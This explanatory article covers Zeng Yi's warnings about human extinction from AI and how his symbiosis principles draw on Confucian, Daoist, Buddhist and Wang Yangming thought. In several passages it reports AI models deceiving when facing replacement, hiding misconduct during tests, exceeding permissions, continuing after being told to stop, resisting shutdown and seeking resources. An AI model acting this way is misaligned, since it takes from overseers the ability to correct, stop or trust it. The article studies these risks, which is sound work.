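# Zeng Yi's warnings of human extinction from AI and their basis in Chinese philosophy

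## Who Zeng Yi is and what he has warned of

Zeng Yi (曾毅, Yi Zeng in Western order) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on AI ethics and safety and on brain-inspired AI, which tries to build AI by modelling how the brain works. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. That July he told the United Nations Security Council that AI poses this risk both now and in the long run. He has also drawn on Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas to describe how people and advanced AI should live together. He shares his name with a virologist (1929–2020) and with other AI researchers who publish as Yi Zeng.

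### Career and posts

Zeng built his career at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where he directed a laboratory for brain-inspired AI and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. His home page, the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab's *Yi Zeng*, also lists a professorship in the School of Humanities at the Academy's university. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government site, includes philosophy among his research interests.

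Zeng founded the Center for Long-term AI; by "long-term AI" he means systems at or above the human level. He is also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which runs safety tests for AI models. In tests of this kind, some models exceeded their permissions or carried on after a human told them to stop. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists among his affiliations a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment", the problem of aligning systems more capable than people. According to the same biography, he serves on China's national committee for AI governance, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He is also a non-resident senior fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, according to UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng*.

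Many of these biographies give an outdated affiliation. Zeng appears to have moved from the Academy to Renmin University of China in Beijing in the first half of 2026, and he still heads the Beijing institute. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) still listed him at the Academy, as did Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the whole world is watching superintelligence"), an interview that the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily printed on 9 January 2026. By 4 July the news site Guancha was introducing him as a chair professor at Renmin's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report that he co-led, gives the same affiliation.

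### Terms, traditions and a dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans in all cognitive abilities, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans in all of them. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit human values.

The best-known argument that AI is an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, credits him with the scenario in which an AI becomes very powerful, finds humans in the way of its goals and removes them. The argument depends on two premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so an intelligent system is not necessarily kind. The second, instrumental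 convergence, is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects both premises for real-world intelligence because of the frame problem, which is the difficulty a computer has in working out which of countless facts matter to its task.

Zeng draws on Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. Confucianism, which goes back to Confucius (551–479 BCE), is an ethical tradition about cultivating virtue in the family, society and government. Daoism, whose classic texts are the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*, teaches people to live in accord with the Dao, the natural course of things, without forcing it. Buddhism came to China from India about two thousand years ago. It teaches that craving and ignorance cause suffering, and that compassion should extend to every being that can suffer.

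Chinese scientists who warn of extinction may have adopted the argument and its vocabulary from Bostrom and other Western writers, or they may have found their own reasons in Chinese thought or experience. The difference matters politically because an official in Beijing can dismiss a foreign worry more easily than a Chinese one.

Chinese and Western scientists have worked together so much on this subject that their views are hard to separate. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports on the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in London in April 2026. Two Western and two Chinese scientists started the series together in October 2023. Later in April 2026, American and Chinese scholars jointly warned of existential risk at a meeting on Capitol Hill, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation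 to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Joint warnings like these are good evidence that the scientists agree, but they provide almost no evidence of who persuaded whom.

Zeng had Western colleagues well before his warnings. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, noted in 2023 that he had co-written a 2020 article on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics. His co-lead on both World Internet Conference reports is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* summarises an interview he gave before a lecture at Peking University in November 2025, in which he said that Steven Spielberg's film *Artificial Intelligence* had influenced him heavily throughout his academic career. In the film, which is about a robot child, scientists try to create a machine with emotions by modelling the human brain, which is close to what Zeng's own field does. The film bears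 more on his choice of work than on his fear of extinction, but it suggests that his thinking does not come from the Chinese classics alone.

### The warnings of 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The full *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists "AI professors from Chinese universities" on a separate line among the notable signatories.

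TechNode counted only three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories: Zeng and two from Tsinghua University, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan. The posted list also includes a fourth academic from a Beijing institution, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. The statement gives no reasons, so signing it shows only that a person accepted its conclusion.

Zeng gave his reasons within the week, in an article that the state-run newspaper Global Times printed on 4 June. His ethics centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, keeps it online as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. He defends both the extinction statement and the earlier open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and argues that neither aims to hold AI back. He writes that developers have a duty to make sure that AI poses no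 existential risk, or at least to make the risk as small as they can, and that everybody else has a right to know about it. He concedes that perhaps only a minority had signed, and expects the majority to follow.

The article distinguishes a long-term danger from a near-term one. The long-term danger would come from AGI and superintelligence, which might see humans as humans see ants. Zeng writes that "many believe" a superintelligence would compete with people for resources and might threaten their survival. This is the argument known as instrumental convergence, though he doesn't use the term, and he reports it as other people's opinion. He argues for the near-term danger himself. Present systems process information without understanding it, so they make mistakes that no human would predict. If one of those mistakes endangered human survival, the system would not understand what survival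 was, and people might notice too late. AI could also exploit human weaknesses by feeding hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding between groups, and people could misuse it deliberately. Zeng also warns of autonomous weapons and of networks that spread a local failure around the world, and none of these near-term dangers requires AGI. He thinks humanity might cope with the long-term danger if research on it starts now, and he calls the near-term one much more pressing.

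Zeng's remedies are fairly conventional. He says developers should release safety solutions, researchers should stress-test systems for every route to an existential threat, and all countries should sit on a Global AI Safety Committee.

Six weeks later, on 18 July 2023, Zeng addressed a larger audience at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, held under the British presidency. The other invited expert, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, spoke first. Clark talked about misuse, unpredictable behaviour and the power of private companies, but did not mention extinction. Zeng mentioned it in his speech, which he introduced as his personal view. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), contains the full speech.

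Most of the speech is about peace. Zeng complained that researchers who apply AI to the UN's development goals concentrate on education and health care and do little for biodiversity, climate or peace. He said governments should use AI to detect disinformation and to defend networks instead of attacking them. He argued that current AI systems should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between states, because they have no real understanding. He found it misleading, even irresponsible, that chatbots use phrases such as "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. He also said humans must keep real control of AI-enabled weapons, which an operator with too much information to take in does not have.

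Zeng's extinction argument comes next and is only a few sentences long. He said that in the near term, nobody has found a way to protect people from an AI that exploits human weaknesses, and that such an AI "would not even know what we mean by humans, death and life". The official record seems to apply this reason to both the near and the long term. Zeng's own published version, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security*, applies it only to the near term, which matches the June article.

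This near-term argument doesn't require a hostile or especially clever machine. A system exploits people's fears and hatreds, they have no defence against it, and it has no awareness that anyone is dying. Adding the autonomous weapons and worldwide networks from the June article would explain how this manipulation could cause a very large catastrophe, but not how it could cause extinction. Killing everyone is much harder, and Zeng offers no scenario in which it happens and no estimate of how likely it is.

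Zeng's long-term concern is that humanity has not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding the solution may take decades. This is the alignment problem that Bostrom describes, in which a powerful machine has no built-in concern for people and nobody knows how to give it any. But Zeng then told the Council that his team's preliminary research pointed to a change in how humans treat one another, other species and the environment, and that all of humanity might have to decide on this together. He proposes changing people as well as the machine, a step that an engineer's account of alignment does not include.

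He did not explain the connection to the diplomats. He develops the idea in his principles on symbiosis and gives a short version in his 2025 lecture at Peking University. In the lecture, he asked students who feared what a superintelligence might do to them whether they had ever thought of protecting ants, over which humans have equally overwhelming power. The obvious objection is that a superintelligence need not copy human behaviour. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could see people treat every ant kindly and still have goals incompatible with human survival. Peng and Zeng partly answer this by arguing that the internet is full of records of bad human behaviour and that a superintelligence will inevitably learn from them. That explains how human conduct could influence a superintelligence, but they do not mention animals there, and a superintelligence could learn about cruelty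 without adopting it.

His requests to the Council were modest and did not include a halt to AI development. He suggested that it consider a working group on AI for peace and security to address both near-term and long-term challenges. He thought experts would find it easier to agree on scientific grounds and could then help Council members make decisions. He also wanted humans to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons and the UN to take the central role in a global framework for AI.

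Zeng names no Chinese thinker, text or school of thought in the recorded speech, and no Western theorist of AI risk either. The closest he comes to a Chinese reference is the phrase "a shared future for all", which echoes the government's slogan of a community with a shared future for humanity. These omissions are weak evidence about where his concern came from, because a scientist with a few minutes before fifteen governments has good reasons to leave Confucius out, whatever he has been reading. The speech does establish that Zeng takes the concern seriously enough to raise it when the other expert did not. Speeches from later years can show whether he still held it, but they can't settle where he got it. He could have given the same speech whether he took the worry from Bostrom and later found support for it in the Chinese classics, or the reverse.

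### The warnings of 2026

The state newspaper China Daily published excerpts from the January 2026 interview in English on 13 February. The interviewer, People's Daily commentator Peng Fei, began with the October 2025 statement in which scientists and public figures called for a halt to work on superintelligence. In the English text, *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng defines AGI as an information-processing tool near or at the human level, but he treats superintelligence as something close to a living being, with its own consciousness. This definition is stronger than the usual one. The World Internet Conference report that he co-led later in the year, by contrast, defines superintelligence by performance alone.

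Much of his case depends on that difference. Developers now align models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Zeng expects this to fail with a superintelligence. Because such a system may be self-aware, he would rather it developed moral intuition, empathy and altruism for itself than obeyed values imposed by people. He does not say how developers could bring this about or check that it had worked.

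The Chinese original is blunter than the English excerpts. Zeng names failed alignment and loss of control as the central risk, and cites research in which language models used deception when they faced replacement and hid misconduct when they recognised a test. He asks what a superintelligence would do if today's models do this. China Daily left these passages out. Both versions keep his demand for an international institution to coordinate AI governance, and his advice to slow down a little and make the foundations safe. The Chinese sources he invokes are official ones, such as the government's Global AI Governance Initiative, and he mentions no philosopher or school.

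Zeng's emphasis had shifted since 2023. In the June article he treated the near-term danger as the urgent one, but in the interview he said that repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can deal with short-term risks, and that the real difficulty is long-term. This is perhaps because Peng was asking about superintelligence.

Zeng returned to the near-term argument at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. According to Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) ("Zeng Yi: the risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed"), he said that the risk persists because people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting their weaknesses. This is almost word for word the sentence he published after the Security Council briefing. The repetition shows a steady conviction, but not necessarily that he had thought the matter through again.

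He also extended his 2023 demand for effective human control from AI-enabled weapons to all AI systems. He said nobody can ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make their decisions. In his view, the trouble begins with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He warned that if people lose control of their own actions to agents, the result will be a social disaster, and that they lose control the moment they want to give up their responsibility. He also seems to have worried about human minds at the same forum, judging by the headline of Guancha's *曾毅：生成式AI让人类的大脑越来越扁平* (2026), in which generative AI is making people's brains "flatter".

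The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report is more cautious. Its writing group, which Zeng headed with colleagues from Renmin and the Beijing institute, ranks fraud, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems. The group calls the likelihood and triggers of existential risk uncertain, but warns that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that losing control could have existential consequences. Dozens of companies and institutions contributed, including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and a note in the report states that it does not represent any individual's position, so the caution may reflect the contributors' views as much as Zeng's.

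## Harmony and symbiosis in his published principles

Harmony (*he*, 和) is the Confucian ideal of different parties living well together without becoming the same. Zeng has included this ideal in AI principles since 2018, five years before he addressed the Security Council. In that address, he suggested that people might have to change how they treat other species. He had already published his reasoning in the symbiosis principles of January 2023.

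### The principles of 2018 and 2019

Zeng led the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which date from 2018. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared them with 26 other sets of AI principles, using keywords to check which of ten chosen topics, such as privacy, safety and AGI, each set mentioned. The Harmonious AI Principles covered eight of the ten, without much detail. The team complained that most proposals centred on human beings, and asked for a "more harmonious design" that would treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

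Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, examined whether people in China, Japan and South Korea see AI as a tool or a partner. She found that Chinese policy was moving towards treating AI as a tool, while Chinese culture was experimenting with partnership. A summary of her chapter in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021) places Zeng's principles on the partnership side. Their aim is harmony between people and machines through mutual respect, empathy and altruism, and they include the ideas that AI should have privacy and that humans should not be biased against it. Zeng knew of a Japanese precedent for some of these ideas, since his 2018 comparison singles out the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, whose 2017 guidelines set a condition for AI to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

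The same summary mentions a Chinese Buddhist idea that everything can be cultivated toward enlightenment and become the Buddha. This refers to a proposal by Hanniman Huang, not Zeng, that AI and robots are a new species which should eventually join human society. Zeng's own reference to Buddhism comes later, in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a set of slides from late 2023 at the earliest. He places the Buddhist *juezhe* (awakened one) beside the Confucian *junzi* (exemplary person) and the Daoist *zhenren* (a person of pure soul) as models for what AGI and superintelligence should become. He does not claim there that machines have a Buddha-nature.

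The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), released on 25 May with Zeng as lead drafter, had much stronger backing. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence unveiled them with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu. Most of the fifteen principles are conventional. They state, for example, that AI should serve humanity and conform to human values, which is the human-centred approach Zeng had criticised a year earlier.

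The principle "Harmony and Cooperation" concerns harmony between organisations, sectors and regions, which should work together to avoid a "malicious AI race", following a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". A separate principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Zeng had therefore publicly addressed these risks four years before he signed the extinction statement. However, the wording does not connect the risks to harmony, and he already knew of Western models. His 2018 comparison included the Asilomar AI Principles, which the US-based Future of Life Institute published in 2017, and noted their caution about AI systems that improve themselves.

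### The derivation from Confucius

Zeng explained the origin of the phrase "optimizing symbiosis" in a 2020 talk to the German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises Germany's government and parliament. In his slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, he treats the phrase as another name for harmony, whose root "can be traced back to Confucian harmony" of about 500 BCE. Above this he places the four-character phrase 和衷共济 (*hezhong gongji*), roughly "of one heart, crossing the river together", which he credits to the Book of Documents, an ancient collection of speeches by kings and ministers. He adds an English gloss about being on Noah's ark for a shared future.

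The attribution is half right. *Hezhong* does come from the chapter he names in the Book of Documents, in which the minister Gao Yao wants those who govern to be respectful and of one mind, but the passage does not mention a boat. *Gongji*, "crossing together", comes from another classic, the *Discourses of the States*, and later writers joined the two terms.

Zeng then lists wider kinds of harmony, first among self, family and governments, then among races and countries, and finally between humans and AI. The early steps are standard Confucianism. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, also describes harmonious relations that start with the family and extend outwards. The last step goes beyond the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, in which he wants harmony between people.

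"Be in Harmony, yet be different!", another line on the slides, echoes *Analects* 13.23, where the exemplary person seeks harmony and not sameness, while the petty person does the reverse. In the *Zuo Tradition*, an early Chinese history, the minister Yan Ying explains the difference by comparing harmony to a soup. He tells his duke that a courtier who always agrees with him is not in harmony with him. A cook balances vinegar, salt and plums against the fish, and nobody would eat water seasoned with more water. Similarly, a good minister points out what is wrong with a plan the ruler likes.

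Yan Ying's soup analogy depends on two conditions that a superintelligence might not meet. The minister and the duke disagree about means but both want a well-governed state, and no ingredient can be so strong that it overpowers the rest. A superintelligence with goals of its own might not share an aim with humans, and it would be far more powerful than they are. Harmony describes the result Zeng wants, but alignment researchers would still have to work out how to achieve it.

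Zeng also groups Confucian harmony with the African philosophy of ubuntu and the Japanese idea of *wa*. Ubuntu ("I am because we are") is reasonably close to Confucian harmony because it makes a person part of a greater whole. *Wa* is a poor match, at least as he presents it, because his slide describes it as "peaceful unity and conformity" within a group, and conformity is close to the sameness that Confucius rejects. He seems to be gathering support for an ideal that many cultures could accept rather than working out what one tradition implies. In an essay against treating AI development as a zero-sum game, Zeng (2021) adds South Korea to the list and hopes that a shared understanding of harmony will inspire coexistence between humans and AI. But he uses "harmony without uniformity" in that essay to mean cooperation between countries with different values. He also notes that China's national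 AI principles include harmony, so the word was an official term as well as a classical one.

The German talk reveals more about the source of his fears. Zeng described Chinese food-delivery platforms whose software pushed riders to go faster, even if they had to break traffic rules and risk their lives, and fined them if they did not. Such systems, he wrote, "do not know what it means to kill people". Three years later he told the Security Council almost the same thing about AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the German talk, he then quoted Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure they really want the purpose they put into a machine. His account of the danger in this talk is therefore based on a Chinese case and an American warning, and he draws on Confucius for the remedy.

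### Nine forms of life and their duties

Zeng's principles first covered animals in September 2022, in the *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* (2022), which he also led. These begin with the idea that all other living beings deserve respect, as humans do. Four months later, in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) extended this to machines. They expect humans will probably lose their place at the top of the "intelligence pyramid", and they ask how people can then live in a future symbiotic society, where humans, other natural life and living AI coexist and benefit one another.

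This society has at least nine forms of life:

- humans, non-human animals and plants, which evolved naturally;
- humans with augmented intelligence, for example through brain-computer interfaces;
- digital humans, which are copies of natural people in the digital world;
- AGI and superintelligence;
- artificial animals and artificial plants.

Zeng, Lu and Sun leave today's AI off the list and class it as "machine intelligence", a lifeless tool that serves the others. Like most researchers, they define AGI and superintelligence by their cognitive abilities, but they add that both are alive. They give no argument for this, although much of what follows depends on it, since people do not normally owe respect or privacy to a tool.

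Eleven principles apply to AGI and superintelligence. Under several of them, developers should model AI on natural intelligence and give it consciousness, emotions and at least as much empathy and altruism as humans have. The drafters believe that consciousness would help AI make safer decisions by letting it truly understand its situation. Under other principles, AI should protect privacy, avoid bias against humans, follow human morality as far as possible, comply with the law, and help people become augmented or digital humans when they explicitly need to.

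Two of the eleven principles resemble the laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his fiction in the 1940s. AGI must not harm humans or "sit back and watch humans being harmed", and it should protect its own existence as long as it does not endanger humans or other intelligent beings. The drafters do not mention Asimov, and they replace his law that a robot must obey people with a requirement to comply with laws. They also want AGI and superintelligence to help write the laws of the new society.

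Under Zeng's principles, humans have six duties. They should respect life, show empathy, respect the privacy of AI as long as it does not threaten human safety, avoid discriminating against higher intelligences, check and verify the AI they create, and adapt their laws. The duty of empathy is a version of the golden rule, under which humans should not do to other types of life what they do not want AGI or superintelligence to do to them.

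The rule clearly resembles *Analects* 15.24, in which a disciple asks Confucius for one word to live by. He answers *shu* (恕), reciprocity, which he explains as not doing to others what you do not want done to yourself. Zeng, Lu and Sun do not cite the passage or any other Chinese text, and negative golden rules also exist outside China, so the wording alone does not prove where they got it. They also change the rule in the 2023 version. Confucius asks people to consult their own dislikes and imagine that others share them, while Zeng, Lu and Sun ask them to imagine what a particular, stronger party might do to them, which still requires empathy but relies partly on fear.

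The five shared duties are to respect one another's values and autonomy, respect different kinds of intelligence, cooperate, build trust, and protect the natural world together. When interests conflict, both sides should reconcile them through empathy and altruism. This is an early form of the idea Zeng later called co-alignment. The more intelligent party has the greater duty to make itself understood.

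The principles only partly preserve the idea of harmony without sameness. They welcome differences in the level and style of intelligence, but call for AI to be "humanized" and to follow human ethics. This is sensible if the aim is to keep people alive, but it makes value alignment a requirement of the symbiotic society and leaves less room for moral difference than the word "harmony" suggests.

### From the treatment of animals to human survival

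Zeng, Lu and Sun warn that if humans cannot live in harmony with existing life, newcomers that match or exceed human intelligence will be less likely to live in harmony with humans. They call symbiosis an issue of human existence, though they don't use the word "extinction". Humans have driven many weaker species to extinction, usually without meaning to, and a superintelligence could do the same to humans.

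The sentence gives no reason why a superintelligence would copy people's treatment of animals. In a 2025 lecture at Peking University, Zeng offered a small piece of evidence that it might, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025). If someone asks a generative AI model about ants, he said, it will generally list ways to use them, as medicine, animal feed or an ingredient in jam. He thinks this reflects a human habit of dividing the world into users and used. The example does suggest that models pick up human attitudes to animals from human writing. But a model that lists uses for ants has no desire to use them itself, and Zeng holds that current systems do not understand what they write.

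Zeng's comparison of people to ants also poses a problem for the argument. People tread on ants because ants hardly matter to their plans, not because they learned to by watching a stronger species tread on its inferiors. If a superintelligence would trample people for the same reason, it will not help that people were kind to ants.

That is more Bostrom's argument than a Confucian one, and Zeng uses it when he wants a concrete example. When a student at the lecture asked about imminent threats, he described an AI told to finish a computation no matter what, which might eliminate humans to monopolise computing resources. He also described what he called a true military case, in which an AI system tried to attack an officer who wanted to stop it. This case closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and then retracted, saying it was a thought experiment. Neither example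 involves how humans treat animals.

Zeng's argument would be more plausible if it were about how the attitudes of the people who build AI shape what they build. Developers who see every other species as a resource may be more likely to build a machine that treats everyone as a resource, and less likely to notice that they have. Zeng comes close to this in his later slides, where he writes that the future society needs "beneficial human" as well as beneficial AI. But in this version of the argument, the attitudes of a few companies matter far more than those of humanity in general, and he has asked all of humanity to change.

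Respect for nature also does not lead to alarm by itself. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* says that China has panicked less than the West about AI partly because Chinese thought, unlike Western thought, does not place humans above nature. Zeng's belief in harmony leads to a warning only because he also believes that a much stronger party is coming and may not be harmonious.

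### Whether intelligence brings empathy

In the symbiosis principles, Zeng, Lu and Sun also expect that a superintelligence will probably far surpass humans in empathy and altruism. They reason that a superintelligence by definition surpasses humans in all cognitive abilities, and that these include social intelligence, which in turn includes empathy and altruism.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which separates goals from intelligence, implies that the last step fails. A superintelligence would presumably be able to work out what people feel, but whether it cared would depend on its goals. Zeng's later slides list cognitive empathy, emotional empathy and altruism separately, and the definition guarantees only the first. Cognitive empathy alone could make matters worse, because a machine that understands people well is better able to exploit their weaknesses.

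Still, the orthogonality thesis allows for a kind superintelligence and doesn't settle how likely one is. That depends on how people build it, and the drafters' advice on building it answers the thesis better than their prediction does. They write that developers should build AI models to "evolve toward a progressively higher level of empathy and altruism", and should take inspiration from natural intelligence, which did produce concern for others in humans and some other social animals. They would not need to prescribe empathy if intelligence automatically produced it. On this reading, they can accept Bostrom's point and treat empathy as something to design in. This reading also makes better sense of Zeng's complaint to the Security Council that nobody had given superintelligence a reason to protect humankind.

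This answer weakens the rest of his argument, because if developers have to design empathy into AI, human survival depends mainly on whether they know how, and much less on whether people are kind to animals.

### When humans may threaten the survival of AI

Under the human duty to respect life, humans may not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups just because humanity would be better off without them. The only exception is if "both groups" pose an extreme existential risk to humans.

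The clause protects only groups, so it does not stop anyone from switching off a single dangerous system, and another principle lets courts end the existence of an AI that breaks the law. The clause also covers only beings that already exist, so it does not require anyone to create them. Read literally, the wording "both groups" would forbid humans to act against superintelligence if AGI were harmless, which is presumably not what the drafters meant.

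A bigger problem is that people might get convincing evidence of an extreme existential risk only when they could no longer act on it, because a superintelligence that meant harm would have good reason to hide its intent. Zeng, Lu and Sun do not define such a risk or say who judges whether one exists. Many alignment researchers would also worry about AI's matching duty to protect itself, because they count resistance to shutdown among the main dangers. The principles make self-protection conditional on not endangering humans, but this helps only if the AI accepts the condition.

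At the Security Council debate where Zeng spoke, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, gave priority instead to ensuring that mankind keeps "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. Zeng's clause is compatible with a stop button for any one machine, but he and his co-drafters would let humans stop living AI as a whole only in self-defence.

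## Wang Yangming, Buddhism and Daoism in his account of moral AI

Zeng proposes building what he calls moral AI, which acts well from its own understanding and empathy, not only from imposed rules. He draws on Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Ming dynasty official, general and Confucian philosopher, to explain why current AI falls short of this.

Wang is a politically safe choice. Made in China Journal's *The Trouble with Wang Yangming* describes how China's government has promoted him and reports that Xi Jinping called his philosophy the quintessence of traditional Chinese culture. A Beijing scientist who cites Wang may have thought hard about him or may just want a name that everyone approves of, so how Zeng uses the philosophy matters more than the fact that he cites it.

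### Innate moral knowing and the four sentences

Wang taught that everyone has a capacity to tell good from evil, which he called innate moral knowing (*liangzhi*, 良知). He took the word from the early Confucian Mencius, who used it for what people know without deliberating. In Wang's view, people do wrong because selfish desires obscure this knowing, not because they lack it.

He also held that knowing and acting are one. His student Xu Ai objected that plenty of people know they should honour their parents and still don't. Wang replied that selfish desire had come between their knowing and their acting, and that people who know but do not act do not yet know. He compared moral knowledge to smelling something foul, since nobody smells it first and then decides to dislike it. Yang Zebo (2023), who discusses Xu Ai's objection at length in *“道德动力学”视域下的“知行合一”* ("The unity of knowledge and action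 in terms of moral dynamics"), argues that any moral theory needs a source of energy to get from knowing to acting, and that Wang found it in a natural human inclination towards the good.

Late in life Wang summed up his philosophy in the Four-Sentence Teaching. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *王陽明的「四句教」* ("Wang Yangming's Four-Sentence Teaching") reproduces his students' record of it, which runs roughly as follows:

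1. The mind in itself has no good and no evil. This is the mind before it responds to anything, which Wang describes as clear and unobstructed.
2. Good and evil appear when intentions stir. A person now wants something, and selfish desire may distort the wanting.
3. Innate moral knowing knows good and evil. The person can tell whether the intention is a good one.
4. *Gewu* (格物) is doing good and removing evil. The leading Confucian school of the time read this term as investigating things, but Wang read it as setting them right, so his teaching ends in action.

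Two disciples argued over these sentences in 1527, as Wang was about to leave on a military campaign. Wang Ji reasoned that if the mind has no good or evil, then intentions can have none either. Qian Dehong replied that acquired habits bring good and evil into people's intentions, and that people need practice to recover their original nature. Wang told them that each view suited a different kind of student. But he warned that people who only contemplate the mind's original state, without working to do good and remove evil, end up in empty stillness. He had a similar complaint about Buddhists and Daoists, whom he came to regard as socially irresponsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming*.

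### Good and evil in a trained model

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) maps Wang's teaching onto machine learning in only a few lines. It says that AI has neither good nor evil before training, and that training on human data brings in both. Developers then use human feedback to help the AI know good and evil, but the paper says this fails because knowing requires understanding, and current AI only processes information. The paper leaves out the fourth sentence, about doing good and removing evil, although that is the one safety depends on. Zeng includes it in his slides, but translates *gewu* as "Moral Knowing", which makes the action a kind of knowledge.

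The second step of the mapping works well, since a model picks up good and bad from human writing much as Qian's students pick up habits. The first step is the problem, because Wang did not think that the mind starts out blank. Ye Yun (2024), in *王阳明“无善无恶心之体”思想重释* ("Reinterpreting Wang Yangming's 'mind without good or evil'"), reports that scholars have usually read his "no good and no evil" either as a supreme good beyond the ordinary contrast or as freedom from attachment. Ye adds two further senses, that the mind does not display its goodness until something prompts it, and that it then recognises right and wrong spontaneously. On all these readings the mind is already the source of good. An untrained neural network is a set of more or less random numbers, with no moral capacity to uncover. It is closer to human nature as described by Mencius's opponent Gaozi, who compared that nature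 to water that will flow east or west depending on where someone opens a channel.

Wang teaches his students to clear away what hides a capacity they already have. He doesn't explain how to create that capacity, which an AI developer has to do.

Wang might still allow machines some share in innate moral knowing. Sun Luyi, in *王陽明の「良知」の再検討* ("Re-examining Wang Yangming's *liangzhi*"), notes that scholars generally treat it as exclusively human, yet Wang equates it with heavenly principle, which all things have. Wang told a student that plants, tiles and stones share it. But if tiles and stones have it, having it doesn't make a machine safe. Liu (2024), in *The metaphysical as the ethical*, reads Wang as making the human mind the sole foundation of moral principles, which would leave machines with no moral source of their own. The reading that suits Zeng best is in *Enactive Moral Agency in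 Wang Yangming*, where Chan (2025) argues that a moral mind, if there is one, has to show itself through a body's interactions with the world. Zeng's group works on robots and simulated agents that learn through such interaction.

A chatbot that can recite a rule and then break it is like Xu Ai's bad sons. Zeng follows Wang's unity of knowing and acting and concludes that the model does not really know the rule. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis suggests instead that a machine could understand perfectly well what is good and not care. Wang denied that this could happen in people, and he may have been right, since people come with the inclination that Yang describes. But the two sides disagree about whether a machine that understood goodness would also be moved by it, so Zeng can't settle the question by citing Wang.

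### Thinking and the self

Immediately after discussing Wang, Zeng and colleagues turn to René Descartes. They argue that understanding comes from thinking and that current AI does not think, because Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" is valid while "you think, therefore you are" is not. They conclude that a machine can think only if its builders first give it a sense of self.

Descartes was looking for something he could not doubt, and found that he could not doubt his own existence while he was thinking. His argument explains how a thinker can be certain that it exists, but not why anything would need a sense of self before it could think. And if the "you" version fails because nobody can observe another's thinking from outside, then proving that AI does not think is as hard as proving that it does.

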